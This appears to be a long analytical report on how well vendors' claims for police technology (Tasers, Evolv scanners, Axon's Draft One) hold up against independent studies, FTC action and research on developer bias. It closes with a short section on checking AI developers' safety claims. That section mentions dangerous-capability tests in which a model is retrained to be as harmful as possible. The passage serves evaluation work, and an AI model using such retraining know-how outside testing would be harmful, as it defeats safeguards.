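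That first-year increase is less alarming than the multiple makes it sound. It amounts to roughly seven deaths at the average number of arrests per department. The survey didn't cover whether officers had used a Taser on the people who died, and the study had no comparison group of cities without Tasers. Deaths from police gunfire also more than doubled, starting in the year of adoption. A Taser's current can't cause gunfire deaths, so the departments may have bought Tasers during unusually violent periods. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that officers used the new weapon too freely at first and escalated some confrontations. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it offers no support for the claim that Tasers quickly reduce shootings.

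A Justice Department review of nearly 300 deaths, which Axon cites, concluded that Tasers did not cause or contribute to most of them. *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)*, a German cardiology review (Ackmann and Steven, 2024), similarly describes the devices as generally safe, with rare serious or life-threatening harm. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but Axon's position that the shock has never killed anyone can be true only if every disputed autopsy is wrong.

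### Who paid for the safety studies

Tasers' manufacturer funded or helped write much of the medical research on them. *Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research* (Azadani, Tseng and colleagues, 2011) covers the 50 human and animal studies published by September 2010 that met its criteria. Two reviewers who didn't know the hypothesis classified each study's conclusion.

| Conclusion | Studies with company funding or authors | Other studies |
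|---|---|---|
| Not harmful | 16 | 7 |
| Unlikely to be harmful | 6 | 8 |
| Probably harmful | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 27 |

Of the company-linked studies, 96% concluded that Tasers were safe or probably safe, compared with 56% of the others. Azadani and colleagues write that linked studies were nearly 18 times more likely to reach that conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio (17.6). The linked studies were actually 1.7 times as likely to reach it. The odds ratio is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 150, and it would have dropped to 8.4 if one more of the linked studies had found harm.

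The association is still strong, and it could have arisen without anyone falsifying data. Some company-funded researchers shocked healthy volunteers in the back, far from the heart, which made a finding of safety more likely. Some independent researchers shocked anaesthetised pigs close to the heart, which made a finding of harm more likely, especially as pig hearts are easier to disturb than human ones. Unfavourable company-funded results may also have gone unpublished.

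Independent researchers can have interests too. Azadani and colleagues acknowledge that some of these researchers may have testified against the company in lawsuits, and the 27 studies they count as unaffiliated include the California survey, which two of Azadani's team helped write. Still, more than half of the unaffiliated studies found Tasers safe or probably safe. A reader who ignored every company-linked paper would therefore be less confident that Tasers are safe but would not conclude that they are generally dangerous.

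### The Taser 10 and the goal of halving gun deaths

Axon released the Taser 10 in early 2023. Omega Research Foundation's *Taser 10* (2025) reports that the British government has approved it for use by British police. The weapon holds ten darts and fires one with each trigger pull. The officer aims each dart separately, so the gap between them no longer depends on a fixed angle. This removes the main weakness of the older models at close range.

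In exchange, the officer has to hit the person at least twice. If each dart has an 80% chance of connecting, two shots complete a circuit 64% of the time and three shots 90% of the time. Whether an officer has time for a third shot depends on how far away the person is. The change also distorts statistics that count every trigger pull, as Los Angeles's do. Because a single dart can't incapacitate anyone, a Taser 10 that worked perfectly would have a 50% success rate by that count.

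Evidence about injuries from earlier models doesn't automatically apply either. According to *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* (2025), a study of volunteers, Axon raised the darts' speed from 53.3 to 62.5 metres a second after an initial evaluation, to help them go through clothing. A dart of the same weight would hit with 38% more energy.

Axon is well placed to find out how the new weapon performs. Its reporting system collects the model, the number of shocks, and the circumstances and outcome of each use. Axon tells police departments that this will help them "communicate the value of your TASER investment". Departments also keep their own records, so they could give the same data to researchers Axon doesn't pay. Counting every encounter in which an officer fired, and publishing the number of darts and the distance, would allow a fair comparison with the X26P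 and Taser 7.

Axon has also set a goal of halving gun deaths between police and the public. This goal is better than its tally of lives saved, because these deaths are counted and Axon can fail to meet the goal. A national fall in these deaths wouldn't by itself show that Tasers caused it, as Smith has acknowledged.

A trial could test the Taser 10's contribution by randomly choosing half of a large group of departments to get it first, while the rest keep their older models. Suppose the whole group would normally have 100 fatal shootings over the study period, about a tenth of the national total for one year. If the Taser 10 halved fatal shootings in the departments that received it, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the same chance of detecting a 10% cut, the group would need about 3,000 expected fatal shootings, or roughly three years of the national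 total.

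## AI weapon scanners and AI-written police reports

Evolv Technologies sells a walk-through weapon scanner, and Axon sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. Both companies say artificial intelligence makes their products better than older methods. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged Evolv's claims in court. Researchers tested Axon's main claim in a randomised trial.

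### What Evolv said its scanner could find

According to Ferguson's (2024) *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, the scanner, Evolv Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry through it. Software compares these readings with stored "signatures" of weapons. A metal detector can react to keys as well as guns, but Evolv claimed that its AI could tell them apart, so visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets.

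BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* quotes Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, as saying the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Evolv also advertised a 70% cut in labour costs compared with metal detectors, a saving that would matter a great deal to a school. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners, so staff account for nearly four-fifths of the annual cost.

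Operators can adjust the scanner's sensitivity. A higher setting finds more weapons but also stops more people carrying laptops. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the seller also gives the false alarm rate at the same setting.

### One test and two reports

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner in Columbus, Ohio. Its public report gave Evolv 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised the result as validation from a "fully independent third party".

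IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained a less flattering, private version of the report through a freedom of information request and shared it with BBC News. In that version, the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or about ten times. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate for those knives could be anywhere from 24% to 61%, but the misses are enough to refute a claim that the scanner detects every large knife.

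Averaging hid the weakness in knife detection. According to IPVM, the public report averaged eight weapon-detection scores into a single score of 2.7. If knives scored 1.3, the other seven must have averaged 2.9. The overall score then gave knife detection no more weight than whether a tablet icon turns red when the connection fails.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and paid for the test, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored NCS4 luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. The NCS4 report went through at least 14 drafts, in which Evolv's staff deleted the knife results and the evaluators' advice to be fully transparent with customers.

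NCS4 replies that it used the tracked changes only to collect feedback, kept control of the document and did not alter individual ratings. It adds that such reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". If so, Evolv was wrong to call the report a validation.

Evolv argues that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and it offered customers the private version under a confidentiality agreement. It is reasonable to keep secret which knives get through, and BBC News also withheld those details. But security concerns don't justify advertising that the scanner has no such weakness.

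### A school stabbing and a subway pilot

In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, walked through an Evolv scanner with a knife and stabbed another student. The district had bought scanners for 13 schools as part of a $3.7 million system. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that staff later found three more knives in the district's schools, each because someone told them about it. The superintendent's conclusion that the system "truly does not find knives" is too sweeping, since NBC Chicago reports that scanners in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives, although they also repeatedly stopped students over laptops.

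New York City police tested AI weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. They released the results two months after the pilot ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024). In 2,749 scans there were 118 false alarms, and officers found 12 knives and no guns. The department wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal or tools riders may carry, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

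The police correctly put the false alarm rate at 4.29% of all scans. At that rate, a station would needlessly stop about 430 of every 10,000 riders scanned. If each knife set off one alert, there were 130 alerts, and an officer who searched someone after an alert would find nothing 91% of the time.

Finding no guns doesn't show that the scanners missed any, since perhaps nobody was carrying one, although the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". Even if the scanners caught every gun, finding none in 2,749 scans is compatible with up to one rider in 900 being armed. Riders with guns could also have refused a scan or used another entrance. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police didn't disclose how many people refused. Plain-clothes officers could have measured the detection rate by carrying unloaded guns through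 the scanners at random times.

The setting also affects the results. Evolv's chief executive at the time had said that the subway was not a good use case, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. False alarms may be more common in schools, where many students carry laptops.

### Evidence before the claim

Under US advertising law, a seller must have adequate evidence for an objective claim before making it, a requirement called *substantiation*. If a company advertises that its untested scanner detects 95% of guns, and a later test finds that it detects 96%, the company still broke the rule because it had no evidence when it made the claim.

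The rule makes enforcement easier because the regulator doesn't have to prove that a product fails. It can instead ask whether the seller had good enough evidence for the claim. The evidence required varies with the product. Justia's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. XXL Impressions LLC et al* (2017) reproduces an order that required human clinical testing before a company could claim that a supplement improves memory. To show that a scanner detects knives, someone competent has to carry knives through it and count the alerts, but no clinical trial is needed.

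Vague claims are harder to test. After the Utica stabbing, Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website to "Safe Zones" and later to "Safer Zones". A single missed knife disproves "Weapons-Free Zones", but "Safer Zones" doesn't specify what the zones are safer than. Even a vague slogan can imply a specific claim, and the FTC's rules cover implied claims too.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

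The FTC filed its complaint in November 2024 under its power over deceptive practices, which it is also using in its 2026 inquiry into AI developers. The commissioners approved the case 5–0. The table compares Evolv's main claims with the allegations, as the FTC and Ferguson summarise them.

| Evolv's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects all weapons | It did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings |
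| It ignores harmless personal items | It flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, with false alarms reaching 50% at higher sensitivity |
| It cuts labour costs by 70% | A setting meant to find more knives could require extra staff, and Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts |
| An independent body validated it | Evolv helped design the test, worked to remove negative findings and sponsored the tester's luncheons |

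The 50% figure comes from Utica, where officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing. The FTC's announcement doesn't define the rate. It could mean that half of all students set off a false alarm, which would be almost 12 times the subway's rate, or that half of all alerts were false, compared with 91% in the subway.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the settlement, which a federal magistrate judge signed on December 5, 2024. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs or test results only if they are not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The evidence must come from qualified people working objectively, with methods their profession accepts. Evolv must create records for ten years, including records of customer complaints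 and copies of its advertisements, and it must produce documents within 14 days of an FTC request.

Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The offer excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after trying them for 45 days. Presumably, these schools had already been able to judge the product. The offer covered about 237 scanners, or 4% of those in use, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). Schools that cancelled owed no further fees but got no refund of earlier payments.

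The commissioners agreed on the complaint but disagreed about this remedy. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the relevant law did not let the FTC rewrite contracts. Ferguson thought the cancellation offer was lawful but "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Even if the FTC shows that a claim misled buyers, it may struggle to get their money back.

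### What the settlement left open

No court decided whether Evolv's claims were false. The company paid no penalty and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law to file a complaint. The order contains no detection rate, so schools can't use it to estimate how many knives the scanner would miss.

Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is misleading, because the FTC's complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at ordinary settings. But the FTC did not seek to ban the scanner or to show that it is worse than a metal detector. NCS4's test couldn't show whether it is worse either, because NCS4 didn't run a metal detector beside it.

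The order requires Evolv to have evidence, but not to publish it. Evolv lists later evaluations by the Transportation Security Administration, a Homeland Security laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance, and a test it commissioned. Only authorised bodies can request two of these reports, and customers can see the commissioned one under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't tell what the tests found. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv previously backtracked on a claim that the UK government had tested its scanners.

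In April 2026 Evolv also agreed to pay $15 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit alleging that it had misled investors about its main product, testing, contracts and accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). That is about 9% of the estimated maximum damages. A filing by Evolv (2026) shows that in August the court gave preliminary approval to a settlement of separate shareholder claims.

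Evolv continued to add customers, with 70 new ones in the second quarter of 2026, and its quarterly revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to $43.8 million, according to results it published in August. The Utah district calls its scanners an "effective deterrent" and reports a strong correlation between their arrival and a fall in weapons brought to school. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the fall. If the count includes only weapons that were found, a scanner that misses knives would also produce a low count.

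### Draft One's promised time savings

Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from a body-worn camera and turns the transcript into a draft report, which the officer must check and edit. The Associated Press (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who used it after searching for suspects for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, but Draft One produced a first draft from his camera's audio.

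Axon promises that its report-writing software, Draft One, will save officers time, and has advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates. KQED reports that the same department also gave averages of 23 minutes without the software and eight minutes with it, a 65% cut. Neither figure shows whether officers used the software for shorter, simpler reports.

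Anchorage police decided not to keep Draft One after a three-month trial. The deputy chief told the city's Assembly that the department had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). According to EFF, she said reviewing the drafts used up time the software had saved.

### The Manchester trial

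*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim with a randomised controlled trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, expected the software to save time. Matthew Barter was a lieutenant in the city's police department.

In the pre-registered trial, researchers randomly assigned patrol officers to write reports with or without Draft One. The trial covered 85 officers and 755 reports. Techdirt reports that the researchers compared time stamps from when officers started and filed each report. The measure therefore included editing time and did not depend on anyone's memory.

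Reports by the same officer tend to take similar amounts of time, because some officers type faster or write more. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, which in its simplest form gives the time for report *i* by officer *j* as

*yᵢⱼ* = α + β*Aᵢⱼ* + *uⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

Here α is the average time without AI, *A* is 1 for reports written with AI and 0 for the others, and β is the effect of the software. *uⱼ* is how slow or fast the officer usually is, and *εᵢⱼ* is the remaining variation specific to that report. Without *uⱼ*, the analysis would count nine reports by one slow officer as nine separate pieces of evidence.

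*No Man's Hand* reports no significant effect on writing time. The researchers also compared how report times changed over a year for officers with and without the software, using 6,084 reports, and again found no significant effect.

The null result is informative because, by a rough calculation, the trial could have detected a saving much smaller than 82%. If a fifth of the variation in writing times comes from differences between officers, the 755 reports provide about as much information as 293 independent ones. If the logarithm of writing time also has a standard deviation of 1, which allows for reports of very different lengths, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 28% and would almost certainly have detected one of 50%.

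The trial is therefore strong evidence against the advertised savings, at least for that version of Draft One in Manchester, but weaker evidence against a small saving. If officers spend two hours of each shift on reports, a 10% saving would be 12 minutes per shift, which the trial could have missed. The paper's conclusion that "no time-savings" can be expected is too strong.

Editing probably explains the result, because officers had to delete irrelevant details, correct mistakes and add facts that the software had missed. Many still believed that Draft One had made them faster, perhaps because editing a draft feels easier than starting from a blank page. This is a serious problem for Axon's evidence, since its promotional material continued to cite time savings from user surveys (Axon, 2025). A survey can establish that officers like a product, but the Manchester officers' impressions of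 their speed didn't match the measured times.

### Newer tools and untested claims

Manchester was the first department in the country to pilot Draft One, and it has since used another program, Police Narrative, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers*. Draft One relies on OpenAI's technology, and language models have improved greatly since the trial, so a current version may need less editing and save more time. A department can test this by repeating the Manchester trial, since its computers already record when officers start and file reports.

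Evidence on other tools is sparse. In a summary published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Adams cites a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. He calls the independent research limited but consistent.

Adams says sellers make two main claims for these products, speed and quality. The Manchester trial tested only speed, so it can't show whether AI-assisted reports contain more errors than ordinary ones, or whether the errors affect some groups more than others. The software works from audio, so it will miss anything an officer saw but didn't say aloud. It could also mishear some accents more often than others, and an officer in a hurry might not notice the mistakes.

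Researchers could test accuracy with staged incidents, where they know what happened. Officers would attend the same scenes and be randomly assigned to write their reports with or without the software. Reviewers who didn't know which reports involved AI would count false statements and missing facts. To test for bias, researchers could have actors with different accents speak the same lines, and the reviewers could compare the errors in what the reports attribute to each actor.

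## Which study designs exposed inflated claims

Police technology vendors rarely made up figures, and exaggerated mainly through their choice of what to count and what to compare it with. Researchers exposed the exaggeration by counting something else or using a different comparison. The table lists eight claims with an outside check of each.

| Claim | Seller's evidence | Independent check | Result | Main cause of the gap |
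|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras cut force by about 60% | Rialto's yearly totals | Review of 30 trials and quasi-experiments | 7% less force on average (20% less to 8% more) | No comparison group |
| ShotSpotter is 97% accurate | Errors that customers reported | Audits of police records in Chicago and New York | Officers confirmed 11% and 13% of alerts | Unreported errors counted as correct alerts |
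| Gunshot alerts help save lives | Response times | Comparisons of victims' survival in Camden and Chicago | No significant difference in deaths | Proxy outcome, too few deaths |
| Crime-prediction software cuts crime by double digits | A 7.4% estimate from a trial by PredPol's founders | Comparison of that trial's randomly assigned days | 1% less crime (7% less to 5% more) | Comparison with no patrols |
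| Tasers subdue people 80–95% of the time | Company statements and one agency's records | Records from 12 police departments | Below 80% in all 12, below 70% in seven | Favourable denominator |
| Tasers have saved over 300,000 lives | 23 incidents in Dallas, scaled up | Quasi-experiment in Chicago | No detectable fall in police gun use | Too few events, no comparison group |
| Evolv's scanner finds all large tactical knives | Public version of a test that Evolv paid for | Release of the private version | Scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs | An average that hid the knife score |
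| Draft One cuts report-writing time by 82% | Officers' own estimates | Randomised trial using time stamps | No significant saving | Impressions in place of measured time |

In the crime-prediction row, only the comparison is independent, because PredPol's founders helped run the trial that produced the data. The evidence in some rows also doesn't refute the vendor's claim. An alert that officers couldn't confirm may still have been gunfire, and the survival studies don't rule out a benefit that would easily justify the price.

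### Where the exaggeration came from

The advertised figures for cameras and crime prediction lacked a proper comparison group. Random assignment exposed this problem in both cases. The Los Angeles crime prediction trial compared days with different maps, and further randomized trials tested cameras in other cities.

A Taser's success rate is higher when it includes people who surrender at the sight of the weapon. Similarly, averaging hid Evolv's poor score for knives. Detailed records exposed both problems, because anyone with the raw counts can leave out the surrenders or calculate a separate rate for knives. Buyers should therefore ask for the counts as well as the percentage.

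SoundThinking relies on its customers to find ShotSpotter's errors. If the company accepts every report, then

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that customers report

The advertised false positive rate of 0.5% would mean a true rate of 1% if customers reported half of all false alerts, and 10% if they reported one in twenty. The auditors in Chicago and New York avoided this underreporting problem by starting from all the alerts instead of the complaints.

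A claim based on a proxy outcome is hard to challenge unless someone measures both the proxy and the harm. The Camden study of ShotSpotter measured deaths as well as response times, and the Manchester trial of Draft One compared officers' impressions with time stamps. Both products would have looked successful if the studies had measured only response times or officers' impressions.

Axon's total of lives saved is based on too few events. Collecting more judgements like those in Dallas would narrow the margin of error, but it wouldn't show what officers would have done without a Taser. Chicago's quasi-experiment was a better test because it could show whether gun use fell as much as Axon's ratio implies.

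### What randomised trials missed

Two of the most misleading percentages, from Rialto and Los Angeles, came from randomised trials but weren't based on comparing the randomly assigned groups. Any other comparison is as weak as it would have been without randomisation, so a reader has to check which two groups a percentage compares. Even a comparison of the assigned groups can mislead if spillover obscures the difference between them, as it may have done in Washington, or if one group also gets an extra patrol car, as in Philadelphia.

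A trial of whether gunshot sensors reduce shootings also couldn't have tested the 97% accuracy claim. If Harwick, the invented city, put sensors in a random half of its police beats and shootings didn't fall, the alerts might have been wrong, or right without deterring anyone. Philadelphia's partly randomised sensor trial was ambiguous in this way, because the extra police responses could have been to false alerts or to real shots that left no trace.

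Record audits were better suited to testing accuracy claims because they checked individual alerts, predictions or Taser uses. They were also cheap, since police had already created the records. It makes sense for a department to audit a product before planning a trial. If most of its alerts are false, the department can avoid paying to test whether they reduce crime.

### Critics made similar mistakes

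Some independent studies overstated the case against a product, often by making the same kinds of errors as the vendors. The MacArthur Justice Center called unconfirmed ShotSpotter alerts "unfounded", the reverse of SoundThinking's error of counting them as correct. The Markup compared Geolitica's predictions to darts thrown at a map but didn't calculate how many crimes random predictions would have matched. Researchers in Chicago and Manchester wrote that a product had no effect when their data could rule out only a large effect.

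*Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) describes a 1974 study in Kansas City that varied how much police patrolled 15 beats. Robbery differed substantially between beats with more and less patrol, but the differences were not statistically significant because there were so few beats. The evaluators concluded that patrol made no difference. Their conclusion drew enormous publicity and, in Sherman and Strang's view, misled the field for almost two decades. A trial at 110 crime hot spots, which Sherman helped run, then found that patrol did make a difference.

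The criminologists Sherman and Strang argue that independent evaluators can have their own reasons to conclude that a programme failed. They may expect a negative result to attract more attention, or come to see a popular programme as a target. Sherman and Strang propose checking for bias in both directions. Warning signs include reporting a null result without the study's statistical power and making too much of negative results from small trials. These checks are useful because they apply to the analysis, whatever the analyst's motives.

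### Developers who evaluate their own programmes

A researcher with no financial stake can also choose a poor comparison, so the cases above don't show whether such a stake changes results. Medicine offers more evidence on this. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

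The equivalent ratio for conclusions about Taser safety was 1.7, but it comes from only 50 studies and is consistent with the medical average. Cochrane's ratio for findings about harm was 1.37, based on only four papers. The interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so it remains unclear whether sponsored studies understate side effects.

Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random assignment and follow-up, and better on *blinding*, which means keeping people unaware of who gets the treatment. But their conclusions were 17% less likely to agree with their results. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the review, lists other ways sponsors can influence a study, including how they frame its question. The Los Angeles trial also had blinding and random assignment, but its headline figure measured something easier to show than whether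 the software beat an analyst.

Two criminologists found a similar pattern when they pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending. Evaluators with great influence over how a programme ran reported substantially larger effects than other evaluators did. Eleven of 12 earlier meta-analyses that tested for such a pattern had also found it. Eisner (2009) argued in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* that conflicts of interest might be responsible and that the evidence could not rule out a substantial problem. If he is right, nobody can work out a programme's true effect from its developers' studies without knowing how large the bias is. The bias may also steer research money towards less promising programmes.

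*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared developer and independent studies of the same education programmes, because developers might get better results simply by studying better programmes. Effects were 1.7 times as large in the studies that developers had conducted or paid for.

The contrast is starker for Triple P, an internationally used parenting programme. In *Innovation, research integrity, and change*, Wilson, Marryat and Thompson list 39 trials that measured its effect on children's behaviour in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing studies. The median effect was 0.553 in the 34 trials with a financially interested author and zero in the five without one. An effect of 0.553 would mean that the average child in the programme behaved better than about 71% of children outside it.

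There were only five trials, and their results ranged from −0.23 to 0.76. At least three of them tested brief versions of Triple P or offered it to families in general, whereas many of the other trials recruited parents of children who already had behaviour problems or disabilities and so had more room to improve. Triple P's developers also analysed the trials and found only a modest difference, which was no longer significant after they adjusted for other features of the studies. They included unpublished studies and defined independence by who had worked on a trial rather than who had a financial interest.

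Developers don't always find larger effects than outside evaluators do. Sherman and Strang helped develop a form of restorative justice in which offenders meet their victims, and evaluated four trials of it in Canberra. The average effect on reconvictions was zero. In eight other trials that outsiders evaluated, reconvictions fell by 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.29). The Canberra meetings replaced prosecution, while most of the others supplemented it, so the difference may have little to do with who evaluated the trials.

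A meta-analysis of 42 crime-prevention studies did not find larger effects when the evaluator was involved in the programme, though one of its three authors had led studies in the sample. More importantly, an academic who helps a police department plan its patrols usually has nothing to sell, so the finding offers some reassurance about researchers who work closely with police, but not about vendors who evaluate their own products.

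### Bias or better delivery

Developers may report larger effects because they analyse and publish results in their programme's favour, or because they make sure staff deliver the programme properly. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) emphasise delivery, describing programmes that succeeded in tightly controlled trials and then failed when independent agencies ran them under looser conditions. Sherman and Strang point out that developers may also pick sites that already run well.

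Independent researchers might also find smaller effects because they use stronger designs. The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed a "stainless steel law" that better evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* cites a review of ten randomised trials of large American federal programmes, nine of which found weak or no benefits. But design quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wolf and colleagues adjusted for differences between studies, and the medical review found few differences in standard measures of quality.

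Separating delivery from evaluation would help to show whether a vendor's better results come from coaching or bias. Suppose a vendor coaches Harwick's officers in using its cameras, analyses the results and finds 30% less force. An outside team then tests the cameras without coaching and finds 10% less. In a third trial, the vendor coaches the officers and outsiders analyse the results. A result near 30% would suggest that the coaching made the difference, and a result near 10% would suggest bias, provided the trial was large enough to tell them apart.

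Seven British trials of restorative justice came close to this arrangement. Sherman and Strang directed the programme while a team at Sheffield University evaluated it, and reconvictions fell by 27% overall. We would expect this if good delivery matters, but no matching set of trials had someone else running the programme.

A cheaper test is to have two teams analyse the same data, so that delivery can't explain any difference in their results. The Los Angeles crime data and Evolv's walkthroughs each yielded both a flattering figure and a much weaker one. These gaps show how much choices about analysis and reporting can matter, though not why people made them.

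Evaluators can also record how faithfully staff follow a programme. If poor delivery explains the weak results of independent trials, results should improve when delivery improves. But independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for young people at high risk of drug use, found that it increased harmful behaviour and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely. Such comparisons need care because delivery isn't randomly assigned.

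Choosing whom to count can also bias a study. The Hechinger Report describes a reading study that dropped struggling pupils from the programme group when they failed to finish but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. That would make even a useless programme look effective. A registered plan to count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to would prevent this. Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing studies, which better delivery of the programmes couldn't explain.

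The delivery explanation is only partly reassuring to a buyer, because most customers will use the product without the developer's help. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a systematic review, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in demonstrations under highly controlled conditions and 0.13 in evaluations of established programmes under more realistic conditions. Los Angeles officers likewise made far shorter visits to PredPol's squares in later years than during the trial.

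### Who held the data, who could refuse and who could publish

Most of the studies that successfully tested vendors' claims used data from the vendors' customers. Washington's city government ran its own camera trial, auditors in Chicago and New York examined police records, and the Manchester researchers used time stamps from the police department's computers. The vendors could not withhold the data in any of these cases.

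Police departments, the vendors' customers, can also refuse to share data. Eight of the 20 departments that APM Reports asked for Taser records sent no usable data. If departments with poor results were less willing to share them, the published success rates are too high. The Markup could audit only one department's crime predictions, because the others did not supply enough patrol records. Public-records laws make such investigations possible, but only when departments have kept the relevant records.

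Important questions remain open where the seller controls access. Nobody outside SoundThinking has published a blind review of a random sample of New York's unconfirmed alerts, and Evolv shares some of its later test results only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?* reports that two of the foundation's planned evaluations fell through because a developer would not accept an independent evaluator. If developers of weak products refuse more often, the average independent result will overstate how well products across the market work.

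A funder can still insist on access, as this foundation does, and a police department can do the same before it signs a contract. The contract should let outside researchers use the product's raw output and publish without the seller's approval. Otherwise the seller could stop cooperating once it saw the results. Wolf and colleagues note that a government or foundation that pays for a study usually expects a report even if the findings are disappointing, whereas a developer can choose not to release one.

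Readers also need to know who had a stake in the findings, and journals have often failed to tell them. *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests* (Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues, 2015) examined articles by developers of four programmes for children and families. According to Wilson and colleagues, 92 of the 134 articles that could be assessed had missing, incomplete or partly misleading disclosures. Eisner's team contacted the journals, which published corrections in 65 cases. In 16 of those, the authors had submitted a disclosure but the journal had mishandled it.

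Sellers should still be able to comment on a draft, because they may notice mistakes. In the British restorative justice trials, the government invited the programme's developers, Sherman and Strang, to comment on the evaluators' final report. They suggested counting how often people reoffended, not only whether they did, and the lead evaluator added the analysis that produced the 27% figure. The suggestion was reasonable, but it meant that the developers helped shape the programme's most favourable independent result. Evolv's staff went much further when they deleted the knife scores from drafts of their scanner's test report. Publishing the seller's comments with the final report would let readers see what changes the seller requested.

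## AI developers' safety claims and who checks them

AI developers make safety claims in *system cards*, which report how a new model performed in tests, and in risk reports and blog posts. The developer usually designs, runs and grades the tests itself. Outsiders have been able to thoroughly check one prominent claim, about driverless cars. To check claims about chatbots, they mostly depend on the access the developer grants.

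### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim is a benchmark score, the share of test items on which a model behaves as intended. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, reported that three of its models had scored 99% on its own test of political even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, found no item count, grader or margin of error for that score on the pages it checked. It also tested two of the models on 36 pairs of mirror-image political prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Those results are consistent with true rates from about 81% to 100%, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 99%.

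Developers also claim that a model's dangerous abilities stay below a threshold. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b (2025) reports that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after staff retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. Like a null result, this finding depends on how hard the testers tried, and another team with better methods might get more capability out of the same model. Because anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, outsiders can try this, which they can't do with a model that stays on the company's servers.

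Developers also claim that their safeguards work. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) has the heading "Our safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, and misuse remained rare". The first half is a causal claim. To support it, Anthropic would need to know where Claude sent people when the safeguards were off, just as a police department needs a comparison group to credit its cameras with a fall in complaints.

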